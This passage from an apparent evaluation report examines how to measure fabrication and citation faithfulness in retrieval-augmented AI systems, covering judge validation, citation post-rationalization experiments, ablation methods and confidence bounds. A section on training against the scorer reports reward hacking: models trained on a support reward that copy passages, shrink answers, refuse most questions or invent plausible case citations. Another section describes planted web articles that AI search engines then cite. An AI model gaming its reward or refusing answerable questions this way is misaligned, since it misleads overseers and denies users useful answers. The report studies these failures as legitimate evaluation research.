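| Textual temporal accuracy | The prose | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| Deterministic temporal accuracy | The structured claims | 0.8625 | 0.7425 |

For the first measure, Claude Opus 5 read only the prose and reported whether one input had become more important, become less important or stayed the same. A program then compared that answer with the correct direction, and the two matched in 399 of 400 cases for both prompts. The second measure was whether the structured output contained a correct claim of the type "temporal trend".

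Kim and colleagues examined the failures and found that all 158 cases that failed the second measure had a "temporal change" claim but no "temporal trend" claim. The program failed them because a type of claim was missing, although the prose usually gave the right direction. This is a simpler explanation than that the judge was too lenient or that adding past periods made the explanations less accurate.

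The two types aren't quite interchangeable, though. "Change" compares the last month with the first, while "trend" is the slope of a line fitted to all six. If an input's share of importance runs 10, 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10.5%, the change is a rise of half a percentage point, but the trend is downward. A program that accepted either claim would need to check each against its own definition.

The 0.9975 also covers only one fact per explanation, the direction. For this measure, the judge had to identify the direction without seeing the evidence, and was not asked to look for unsupported statements. An explanation could give the right direction, add an invented reason for it, and still count as correct. Kim and colleagues separately had the judge rate whether the prose stayed within the evidence, and the ratings averaged about 4.9 out of 5. They report no comparison of those ratings with human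 labels, so it is unknown how well the judge detects invented reasons.

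## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

Even a validated judge can't tell whether the model took a figure from r7 or from its training data. To find out, the evaluator has to change the model's input and run the model again.

### The causal definition

For Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation names a retrieved document that supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They doubt that any single test could establish the causal effect, and instead name two things that should hold if a citation is faithful:

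- If someone alters the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from memory.
- If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citation should stay where it was, as long as the answer does.

Failing one of these tests counts against a citation, but passing both doesn't prove that the citation is faithful.

### What happens inside one model

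A correct fact followed by a citation can mislead readers about how the model produced the answer. They will assume that the model found the fact in the source, wrote it down and then cited it. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for that process inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found something different.

The researchers ran each question twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", one run included the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the other an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it. They then used activation patching, copying internal values from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measuring how much this changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence.

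The word "Uganda" in the question was one influential location. Although the question is the same in both runs, swapping the internal values at that word could restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark a name that occurs in both the question and the document, and this mark affects whether it cites. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss expected. They conclude that a name-matching process may produce the citation alongside the answer, rather than the answer leading to the citation.

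The study tested only one small model on one-sentence documents. The model could also succeed at the task just by matching names, because the irrelevant sentence was about something else. But the study gives a plausible mechanism for citations that look right and have little to do with how the model found the answer.

Van Dort and Heuss argue that only examining a model's internals can establish faithfulness. Evaluators of commercial systems can't examine those internals, but they can change the input to learn whether a document affects the answer, though not how.

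### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text would change which source a model cites. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers, and 1,444 real user questions from the Natural Questions dataset. A search component supplied five Wikipedia passages for each question.

1. The model answers the question with citations.
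2. The researchers take a cited statement from the answer, usually a fragment of two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that statement.

A stray phrase at the end of a document is not evidence for anything, so the researchers treat a citation to it as a sign of post-rationalization, or citing after the fact.

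| Document that received the phrase | Altered cases | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answer repeated the old statement in 63% to 70% of cases. The 12% is a share of only those cases (116 of 936), and the other two percentages appear to be calculated the same way.

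The paper's headline figure, "up to 57%", is therefore the rate in the worst of three conditions. It is the share of repeated statements for which Command R+ cited a document that the researchers had altered to contain the statement's words. The abstract applies the figure to "citations" in general, which encourages readers to mistake it for the share of ordinary citations that the model attached after the fact. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and applies it to current RAG systems as a whole.

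### The reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, they asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

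They always planted whichever four consecutive words of the claim had the most characters. To score the new answer, a program found the sentence most similar to the original claim and checked whether that sentence cited the altered passage.

They also added a control, which is the same set of passages without the planted words. A model might cite the passage anyway, so they subtract the control rate:

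attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

The main test plants the four words in a passage that the search returned but the model did not cite for that claim. The control rate is zero by design, because deleting the words restores the original prompt. The model always picks the most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim.

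| Dataset | Claims tested | Citation moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Natural Questions) | 371 | 52 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 319 | 29 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 433 | 64 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 864 | 25 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise this as about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, the rate was one in eleven. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower, perhaps because its passages come from the wider web or because its answers are longer. The rate measured on one dataset is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

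All four rates are far below 57%. Scoring explains part of the difference, since Khan and Bhuyan count every claim, not just those whose words reappear. They point out that the four words recurred in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything, so a word's reappearance shows only that the model repeated itself. But scoring can't explain the whole gap, because even if only 60% of the NQ claims had qualified and every moved citation was among them, the rate would have been about 23%. The two studies also differ in the model, the prompt and the choice of words to plant, and nobody has tested these separately.

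### A high rate that came from the sampling rule

The control matters most when the researchers insert the words into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the program counts a citation to that passage anywhere in the new answer, the model appears to cite it because of the inserted words 79% to 90% of the time.

Suppose an answer cites passage 2 for Heath Ledger's birthplace and passage 1 for his role as the Joker. The researchers then plant words about the Joker in passage 2. The new answer still cites passage 2 only for the birthplace, but the program counts the planted words as having worked, even though the citations are the same as before.

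In the control, which has no planted words, the rate is 100% because the researchers selected only passages that the original answer had cited. Subtracting the control from the raw rates of 79% to 90% gives attributable rates between −10.4 and −21.1 points, so the raw rates reflect how the researchers chose the passages. When the program counted only citations attached to the matching claim, the attributable rates were 10.6 to 19.7 points, but three of the four datasets had too few questions of this kind for a reliable estimate.

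Wallat and colleagues' 55% figure comes from the same kind of document, but it may not have this problem because they tried to match each citation to its original statement.

### Agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers had trained all three from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer. The table shows each agent's attributable rate minus the original model's, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

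| Agent | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's rise on RAGTruth. This isn't surprising, because the rewards covered correct answers and, for R-Search, steps in the search, with no penalty for citing the wrong passage.

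The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 percentage points. On NQ, that would mean halving the rate, so the study could easily have missed a drop from 14% to 11%. The researchers also turned off the agents' own search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but the study doesn't show whether the agents cite more faithfully when they search for themselves.

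### What a moved citation proves

When the citation moves to the cartoon summary, it shows that four words of matching text can change which passage the model cites. It doesn't show that the model answered from its training data without using the Heath Ledger article. The model could have taken the answer from that article both times and chosen the citation in a separate step, by matching words. In that case, the second citation would still be wrong even though the answer came from the article.

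Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that a model told to answer from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the altered one, because that passage now contains the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this is the case. The explanation is more convincing when the planted words state the whole claim than when they are a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the".

If the model still cites the original source after an altered one is planted, that is also weak evidence that it used the original. It may have answered from memory, in wording closer to the original than to the altered source. Planting is a good test of how the model selects citations, but evaluators who want to know where the answer came from need to change the source itself.

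### Removing, isolating or changing the source

An evaluator can do this to r7 in three ways.

| Change to the prompt | Result that suggests r7 mattered | Result that leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Remove r7 | The model no longer gives $12.4 million | It still gives $12.4 million |
| Keep r7 and remove everything else | The model still gives $12.4 million | It gives another figure or declines to answer |
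| Change 12.4 to 13.1 in r7 | The model gives $13.1 million | It still gives $12.4 million |

*The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for removal:

score = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

The evaluator can estimate this difference by running the model several times with r7 and several times without it. If the model gives $12.4 million in all 20 runs with r7 and in 1 of 20 without it, the score is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. For a famous company whose revenue the model learned in training, it might give the figure in all 20 runs with the record and 18 of 20 without it, for a score of 0.10. This low score shows that the model didn't need r7, but not that it failed to use r7 when the record was provided.

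Keeping only r7 has a similar weakness. If the model has memorized the figure, it will give the right answer with or without r7. The evaluator should therefore also run the question with no evidence.

Changing the figure usually gives the clearest result, because memory and the record then lead to different answers. If the model writes 13.1, it must have read the record. If it keeps writing 12.4 with no other source for that number, it is probably relying on memory, as Llama 4 Scout did when it corrected the deliberately false date of the Battle of White Mountain. Totals and growth rates that depend on the figure must change too, or the model may reject the new figure because the record is inconsistent. The result strictly applies only to the altered prompt, since a model might follow r7 when it matches the model's memory but not when it conflicts.

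### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers have names for the results of keeping and removing selected text. Let *S* be the sentences that an attribution method picks out as the source of a statement. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, define:

sufficiency = how well the statement survives when the prompt contains only *S*

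comprehensiveness = how well the statement survives when the prompt contains everything except *S*

faithfulness gap = sufficiency − comprehensiveness

Under these definitions, good attributions have high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness. Some other papers report comprehensiveness as how much the removal damages the statement, so higher is better.

Rezaee and colleagues wanted to trace statements back to the prompt without rerunning the model for every answer. They trained a small network to tell real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones, then used it to train a second network that picks out the prompt sentences behind a given output sentence. In one test, language models wrote biographies from lists of short facts. The researchers reran each model with and without the facts the second network had picked out, and an entailment classifier scored whether the new output still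 contained the original statement.

| Model and method of choosing the facts | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained network | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model's own choice | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random choice | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained network | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.228 |
| Gemma-2-9B, the model's own choice | 0.714 | 0.425 | 0.289 |
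| Gemma-2-9B, random choice | 0.531 | 0.814 | −0.283 |

The paper's claim that the trained network beats the models' own explanations holds for Llama but not for Gemma on this measure, which the paper treats as the most important. The network beat the explanations for both models on two other measures, similarity of meaning and word probabilities.

Comprehensiveness stayed above 0.4 for every method in the table, so removing the chosen facts never came close to eliminating the statement. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to write plausible text from memory. The scoring may also contribute, since the classifier had to choose between "entailed" and "contradicted", with no option for a statement that the new text doesn't mention.

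They describe their method as observational, not causal. It learns which sentences tend to go together, so it produces a list of likely sources to test, and the evidence of influence comes from the reruns.

### When two sources contain the same fact

Removing one source at a time can't show whether the model used that source if another contains the same information. For example, if the prompt includes source r7 and a copy of it, and the model needs only one of them to give the right figure, it will still give that figure when either one is removed.

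| r7 | Copy of r7 | Probability of the claim | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 95% | 3 |
| Present | Removed | 95% | 3 |
| Removed | Present | 95% | 3 |
| Removed | Removed | 5% | −3 |

When two records contain the same fact, removing only one doesn't change the answer, so an evaluator who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Removing both shows that the model depends on having at least one. The simplest remedy is to find every record that contains the fact and remove them together.

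Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, offer a more general method:

1. Split the evidence into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and record how probable the original statement now is. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log odds of the statement from which sources were present. Each source's weight is its attribution score.

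A statement usually depends on only a few sources, so the fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, which keeps the number of reruns low. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

To compare attribution methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the *k* sources that a method scores highest and measure the damage:

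drop = log P(statement | all sources) − log P(statement | all sources except the top *k*)

A larger drop means that the method found sources that mattered more.

In the example with two identical records, random removal does better than removing one record at a time because it gives both records credit. Adding r7 doesn't change the log odds when the copy is present and raises them by 6 when it isn't. The same is true of adding the copy, so each record has an average effect of 3. But a linear model adds the two effects together, so it can't represent the fact that either record is enough on its own. Fitted to the four rows above, it predicts an 18% chance of the claim with neither record, when the true figure is 5%. The method also requires the probability that the model assigns to a given piece of text, which many commercial services don't provide.

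### The smallest text that reproduces the answer

Another approach looks for a small piece of text that is enough to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, call a set of sentences "verifiable provenance" if the same model, given only those sentences, returns an equivalent answer. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

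Their work began with journalists extracting officers' names from police records, which could run to 35 pages each. Deleting sentences one by one until the answer changed took over two hours per question on one dataset of long documents. Their system instead divides the text into blocks, ranks them by relevance, finds a small group that reproduces the answer, and only then deletes individual sentences.

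This approach handles duplicates well, because r7 and its copy are each a minimal set and the system can search for more than one. It can also expose answers the model gives from memory, because the minimal set is empty if the model answers the same way without any text.

Asking the model for its sources worked much less well. Lin and colleagues had three models list the sentences behind an answer, then reran each model on only those sentences. GPT-4o gave an equivalent answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 65%, and Gemini 2 Flash about half. These models are old now, but the check is easy to repeat on a newer one.

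Text that reproduces an answer may still not help a person verify it. Lin and colleagues use the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone gives the same average, so {3} is a minimal set, but nobody could use it to check the calculation. The evaluator still needs to judge whether the text supports the claim.

### Training models to report what influenced them

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model can report its sources accurately. The model ends its answer with a line that names the information it relied on, or "none". To check this line, the researchers remove one piece of information and have the model answer four more times.

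- The piece was influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to, but did so at most once in the four runs without it.
- It was not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or had not given that answer in the first place.
- If the model gave that answer in exactly two of the four runs, the researchers leave the case out.

The model can then make two kinds of error. It can fail to name something that influenced the answer (an omission) or credit something that didn't (a false attribution). The main score, balanced accuracy, is one minus the average of the two error rates, so a model that always names the source and a model that never names it both score 0.50.

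Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on questions where the user suggested an answer. They measured how well a model's naming the suggestion predicted whether the suggestion had changed its answer. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. Nine models named the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference. Models may treat retrieved documents differently from a user's suggestion, so these figures aren't error rates for citations.

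The researchers then trained four open models on their own answers, with the last line corrected to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. On long passages arguing for a wrong answer, which are closer to retrieved evidence, one model improved from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84, depending on the training run. The three models tested with two conflicting pieces of information reached only 0.75–0.79. Training on user suggestions alone made the reports about other sources worse.

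The test counts a document as "not influential" if the model would have given the same answer without it, even though the document may have reinforced that answer. Where the stakes are high, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model without each source in addition to reading its report.

### Does influence matter to the reader?

A model may have memorized the $12.4 million figure and also have r7 in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues' training would teach it to report "none" in this case, but the citation scores described earlier would be higher if it cited r7, which most readers would probably prefer.

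The case for ignoring influence is that readers usually want to check a claim, and for that they only need the source to support it. Someone who opens r7 and finds $12.4 million can rely on the figure as much as they rely on the record, however the model arrived at it. People also write from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and nobody calls the reference false if it supports the sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that supporting and causal sources serve different purposes, and present their method as a tool for finding the causal ones.

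Wallat and colleagues reply that checking support is hard in fields such as law and medicine, where a reader may not fully understand the cited document. Such a reader takes the citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. If it didn't, they trust the answer more than they should. The argument is stronger because so few people open the sources at all.

A decent support test would reject the citation in Khan and Bhuyan's example of post-rationalization, because the cited cartoon summary has "Heath Ledger plays the" stuck on the end of an unrelated plot. The example therefore doesn't show, as they also claim, that post-rationalization misleads a careful reader, who will open the cited passage, find the words of the claim and be reassured. Testing for influence adds something to a support test only when the cited source does support the claim.

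Influence matters most in those cases to whoever runs the system. If the company corrects its 2024 revenue to $12.9 million, a model that reads r7 will give the new figure, while one that answers from memory may keep giving the old figure and citing r7. Both would have passed every support test before the correction. Testing for influence also helps diagnose failures. If the claim about demand in Asia disappears when the evaluator removes the revenue growth from r7, the model was probably inventing a reason for the rise, but if the claim remains, the model may have learned it in training.

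A reader checking a single answer therefore needs to know first whether the source supports it. A supported claim is not a fabrication under this report's definition, even if the model recalled it from training. Operators who expect their records to change should also test whether the source influenced the answer. They can change figures in a sample of records and check whether the answers change too, starting with the figures most likely to be revised, such as prices, dosages and provisional accounts.

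## From a passing score to a statement about fabrication

Suppose an evaluator checks 150 answers with a validated judge and finds no fabrication. This result puts an upper limit on how often the system fabricates, but it doesn't show that the system never does.

### When the evaluator finds nothing

If a system fabricates in a share *p* of its answers, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no fabrication is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

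*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

For 150 answers, the bound is about 2.0%. An operator who serves 100,000 answers a month can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about 2,000 of them contain a fabrication, but can't rule out 1,000.

The bound holds only if the check catches every fabrication. If it catches only a share *s*, the evaluator must divide the bound by *s*. With a check that catches 80%, the bound becomes 2.0% / 0.8, or about 2.5%, and with one that catches 63%, it becomes about 3.1%.

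The table shows how many answers an evaluator has to check, without finding any fabrication, to support a given statement.

| Statement, with 95% confidence | Check catches everything | Check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of answers contain a fabrication | 59 answers | 74 answers |
| At most 1% | 299 answers | 373 answers |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 answers | 3,744 answers |

Finding a single fabrication in 150 answers raises the bound from 2.0% to 3.1%, before any adjustment for misses.

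The answers also have to be independent, and the questions have to resemble the ones users ask. Suppose the 150 questions cover only 30 records, with five questions about each. If a confusing record tends to spoil all five answers, the evaluator has closer to 30 independent cases than 150, and the bound for 30 is 9.5%.

### Claims and whole answers

A 99% support rate applies to single claims, but readers see whole answers. If each claim has a 0.99 chance of being supported and the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 claims in an answer are supported is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 18% of 20-claim answers would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with about 5% of five-claim answers.

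Claims in the same answer aren't independent, because the model writes them from the same evidence and often builds one on another. If it misreads the 2023 revenue in r7 as $10.8 million, it will also get the growth rate wrong. In 100 answers with 20 claims each, a 1% error rate means 20 unsupported claims. They could all be in one answer or spread over 20, so the share of answers containing an unsupported claim could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

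In the audit of Google AI Overviews described earlier, the overviews averaged about 13 claims, and 89% of claims had at least vague support. If every overview had 13 claims and each claim's support were independent of the others', about 22% of overviews would have had support for every claim. The actual figure was 41.9%. Differences in length explain some of the gap, but unsupported claims probably also cluster in certain overviews. An evaluator should therefore count the answers that contain unsupported claims directly, instead of estimating their number from the share of claims that are supported.

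Clustering also makes the claim rate less certain than it looks. A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which has to draw whole answers:

1. Draw as many answers as the test contains, at random and with replacement, keeping all the claims of each answer together.
2. Calculate the share of unsupported claims in the drawn set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

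In an invented test of 200 answers with 20 claims each, 40 of the 4,000 claims are unsupported, all in four answers. Resampling single claims gives an interval of about 0.7% to 1.3% for the unsupported rate. Resampling whole answers gives about 0.25% to 2.0%, because a resampled set may contain one of the four bad answers or eight copies of them. Gupta resampled whole explanations 10,000 times because the claims in each one share a spending profile, a goal and a model. If several questions use the same record, the evaluator should resample whole records.

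The bootstrap doesn't work when the test contains no fabrications, because every set drawn from it will also contain none, and the interval will run from zero to zero. The formula for the upper bound still works.

### Scoring what a filter leaves

Some systems, such as VERITYGATE, delete claims that fail a check before the user sees the answer. If the evaluator then scores the remaining text with the same check, every claim passes, even though the model writes exactly as it did before.

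Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fabricated. The filter's judge catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, so it removes 80 fabrications and 45 good claims. The user gets 875 claims, 20 of them fabricated. The fabrication rate is 10% for the model and 2.3% for the text users read, but scoring the filtered text with the same judge gives 0%. The filter improves the product, and 2.3% is a fair figure to publish for it, but measuring that figure requires human labels or a different judge. Retries cause the same problem if the logs keep only the last attempt, so Khatchadourian recommends recording each retry separately from the attempt before it.

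Many systems also shorten retrieved passages to save space before the model reads them, which can change the evidence. A summary of r7, for example, might wrongly add that demand in Asia drove the rise. An answer that repeats this would match the summary but not r7. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores each citation against both the shortened text and the original passages, and calls a gap between the two scores a sign of "attribution laundering". The paper acknowledges a weakness in the second score, because the same entailment model helps pick the original passages and then judges whether they support the claim.

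### Answers missing from the denominator

Excluding answers that a program can't score can greatly change a result. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained and compared five methods for making models more factual. One of them, FAITH, trained the model on short answers, and the model then gave very short replies even when asked for long ones. On one set of these requests, its precision was 0.101 when answers with no checkable claims counted as zero, and 0.781 when those answers were excluded. The two figures imply that only about one answer in eight contained a checkable claim.

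A parser, the program that reads a model's output, can also turn a malformed output into a valid one. In Khatchadourian's tests of financial agents, whenever the parser couldn't find a decision in the text, it recorded the last option on the list, such as "quarantine". The logs don't show which decisions came from the model and which from the parser.

Counting unreadable outputs as failures can mislead in the other direction. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an average citation score of 0.107 for a legal model, mainly because every answer without a recognisable citation got a zero. The paper warns against treating the score as a hallucination rate. Reporting unscorable answers separately, as described earlier, avoids both problems.

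### Training against the scorer

A developer can use a support score as a reward during training. *DR Tulu* (2025), for example, bases its citation reward on whether the cited identifiers exist, how well the sources support each claim according to a judge, and whether the sources are relevant. If an evaluator reports the same quantities using the same judge, a high score may only show that the model learned to score well with that judge.

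In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from such a reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of its sentences that a checker accepted as supported by the retrieved passages. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. They also tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a penalty for copying.

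| Training | Support score | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training on the support reward made the model copy, because copied sentences almost always pass the checker. The checker rejected the original model's own sentences 3.7 times as often as the ones it copied. Each safeguard reduced the copying, but the resulting models still wrote shorter answers than the original model and refused more questions.

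Using a different scorer did not reveal all of this. Pham and colleagues had Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judge only the sentences the models wrote themselves. It usually found fewer errors after training, so in a narrow sense the gain was real. But the lowest average error rate in the main comparison, 0.9%, came from the copy-penalty model, which refused about 80% of questions across five datasets. An evaluator needs to measure length, refusal rate and coverage as well as use a second judge.

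They then changed the reward so that a sentence earned credit only if the model wrote it itself, it added something to the question, and the passages supported it. These gains held up better. Across four models and five datasets, the median fall in the error rate was 38% as measured by Gemma, and the median increase in supported sentences per answer was 46% as measured by a separate checker. Human annotators who checked one of the models found that the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. The new reward also made models less likely to refuse questions that the passages didn't answer, and on those questions a judge preferred the original model's refusals.

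Other experiments give mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using either a weak or a strong judge. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply, but the score from a panel of reference judges rose much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gain as training continued. The strong judge narrowed the gap between the reward and the panel's score but did not close it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) rewarded a search agent for reasoning that stayed faithful to the retrieved text. A related measure outside the reward also improved, but another gain was unstable on general questions.

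Amatya and colleagues had the most discouraging results. They could not fully reproduce the published gains of any of the five methods they tested. When they trained the same model with each method and scored the results in the same way, none did substantially better than the untrained model. These methods aim at factual accuracy, not citation support. Longer training might also have helped, since the researchers used smaller training budgets than the original papers.

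Rewards can also favour the appearance of good sourcing. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple automatic judge compared text from models before and after assistant training, and preferred the later text in 86% of pairs. When both texts had the same number of citations, the preference almost vanished, with 856 ties in 904 pairs. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* learned to produce about ten times as many citations. All 12 case names that the program found passed a format check, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

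An unchanged score can be just as uninformative. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* describes a small model that was trained on a grounding reward, which changed 89.9% of its 948 answers. The share of expected answers it gave barely moved, from 0.299 to 0.297, and it cited about as many sources as before. Those two measures can't show whether the rewritten prose was more or less faithful.

Trying 20 prompts on the same questions and keeping the one with the best score fits the system to the scorer, even without any training. The final test therefore needs new questions as well as a different judge.

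### Full support from a false source

In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), search consultant Lily Ray recounts asking the search engine Perplexity for news about her field in 2025. The answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google and cited two sources. Google had released no such update. Both sources were marketing agencies' blog posts, which Ray identified as AI-generated. If the posts contained the details in the answer, as her account suggests, the answer would pass a support test. The second citation adds little evidence that the update happened, because blogs that copy each other are not independent sources.

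In January 2026 Ray published a made-up article about another Google update, including a joke about leftover pizza. Google's AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours. ChatGPT also repeated it, but noted that it didn't match Google's formal communications.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied the same effect with controls. They invented a concept, confirmed that it had almost no prior presence on ten AI search platforms, and published articles about it on ordinary websites that those platforms often cite. Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles within seven days. After a platform's first citation, 62.9% of its answers cited the articles and 32.2% repeated details the researchers had planted. They then tested ten more invented topics, and nine led to citations or repeated details.

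Platforms sometimes cited the articles without repeating the false details. Perplexity, for instance, repeated none of the planted details in 35 answers, although with so few answers the 95% interval for that rate reaches 9.9%. For a topic that people had already written about, only 3.5% of answers repeated the planted details. A false page probably has the most influence when there is little else to retrieve. Deleting the articles didn't immediately stop the citations.

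We don't know how much false material these systems cite overall. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through four AI search engines, and a detector flagged about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-generated page can be accurate, so the 16% does not measure how many of the cited sources are false.

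An answer can also be accurate without being fully supported by its sources. Ray cites a *New York Times* test in which 91% of AI Overviews were accurate, but the linked sources did not fully support 56% of the accurate ones. A support score therefore can't replace a check on truth. To check the claim about the Google update, the evaluator would have to look for an announcement from Google itself.

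### A report card

The card below is for a hypothetical system that answers questions about company records. Each question concerns a different company. The third column gives the strongest claim that each result supports.

| Item | Result | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Text read | All the prose in the model's first attempt, with the cited records and no filter | "These results describe the prose as the model wrote it." |
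| Missing answers | 10 of 160 questions produced no readable answer | "In this test, 6% of questions got no readable answer." |
| Unit scored | A whole answer, which fails if it contains one fabricated claim | "Reviewers confirmed no fabrication in 150 answers." |
| Question types | 30 answers each for evidence that was present, absent, partial or in conflict, and for nonexistent entities | "For any one type, at most about 12% of answers contain a fabrication, with 95% confidence, if the judge catches 80%." |
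| Judge's errors | Caught 160 of 200 known fabrications and passed 950 of 1,000 supported claims; people found all 31 of its flags in this test to be false alarms | "The judge catches about 80% of fabrications like those in the labelled set." |
| Interval | 0 of 150, for an upper bound of 2.0%, or 2.5% after allowing for misses | "At most about 2.5% of answers to this mix of questions contain a fabrication, with 95% confidence, if the judge catches 80%." |
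| Coverage | 210 of 300 relevant facts | "The answers left out about three in ten relevant facts." |
| Source use | After a change to one figure in each of 40 records, 34 answers gave the new figure and 6 the old one | "Answers usually follow the record, but correcting a record may not correct the answer." |
| Development | Developers had no access to these questions or this judge | "The developers did not tune the system to this test." |
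| Truth of the records | Not checked | No sentence about whether the answers are true |
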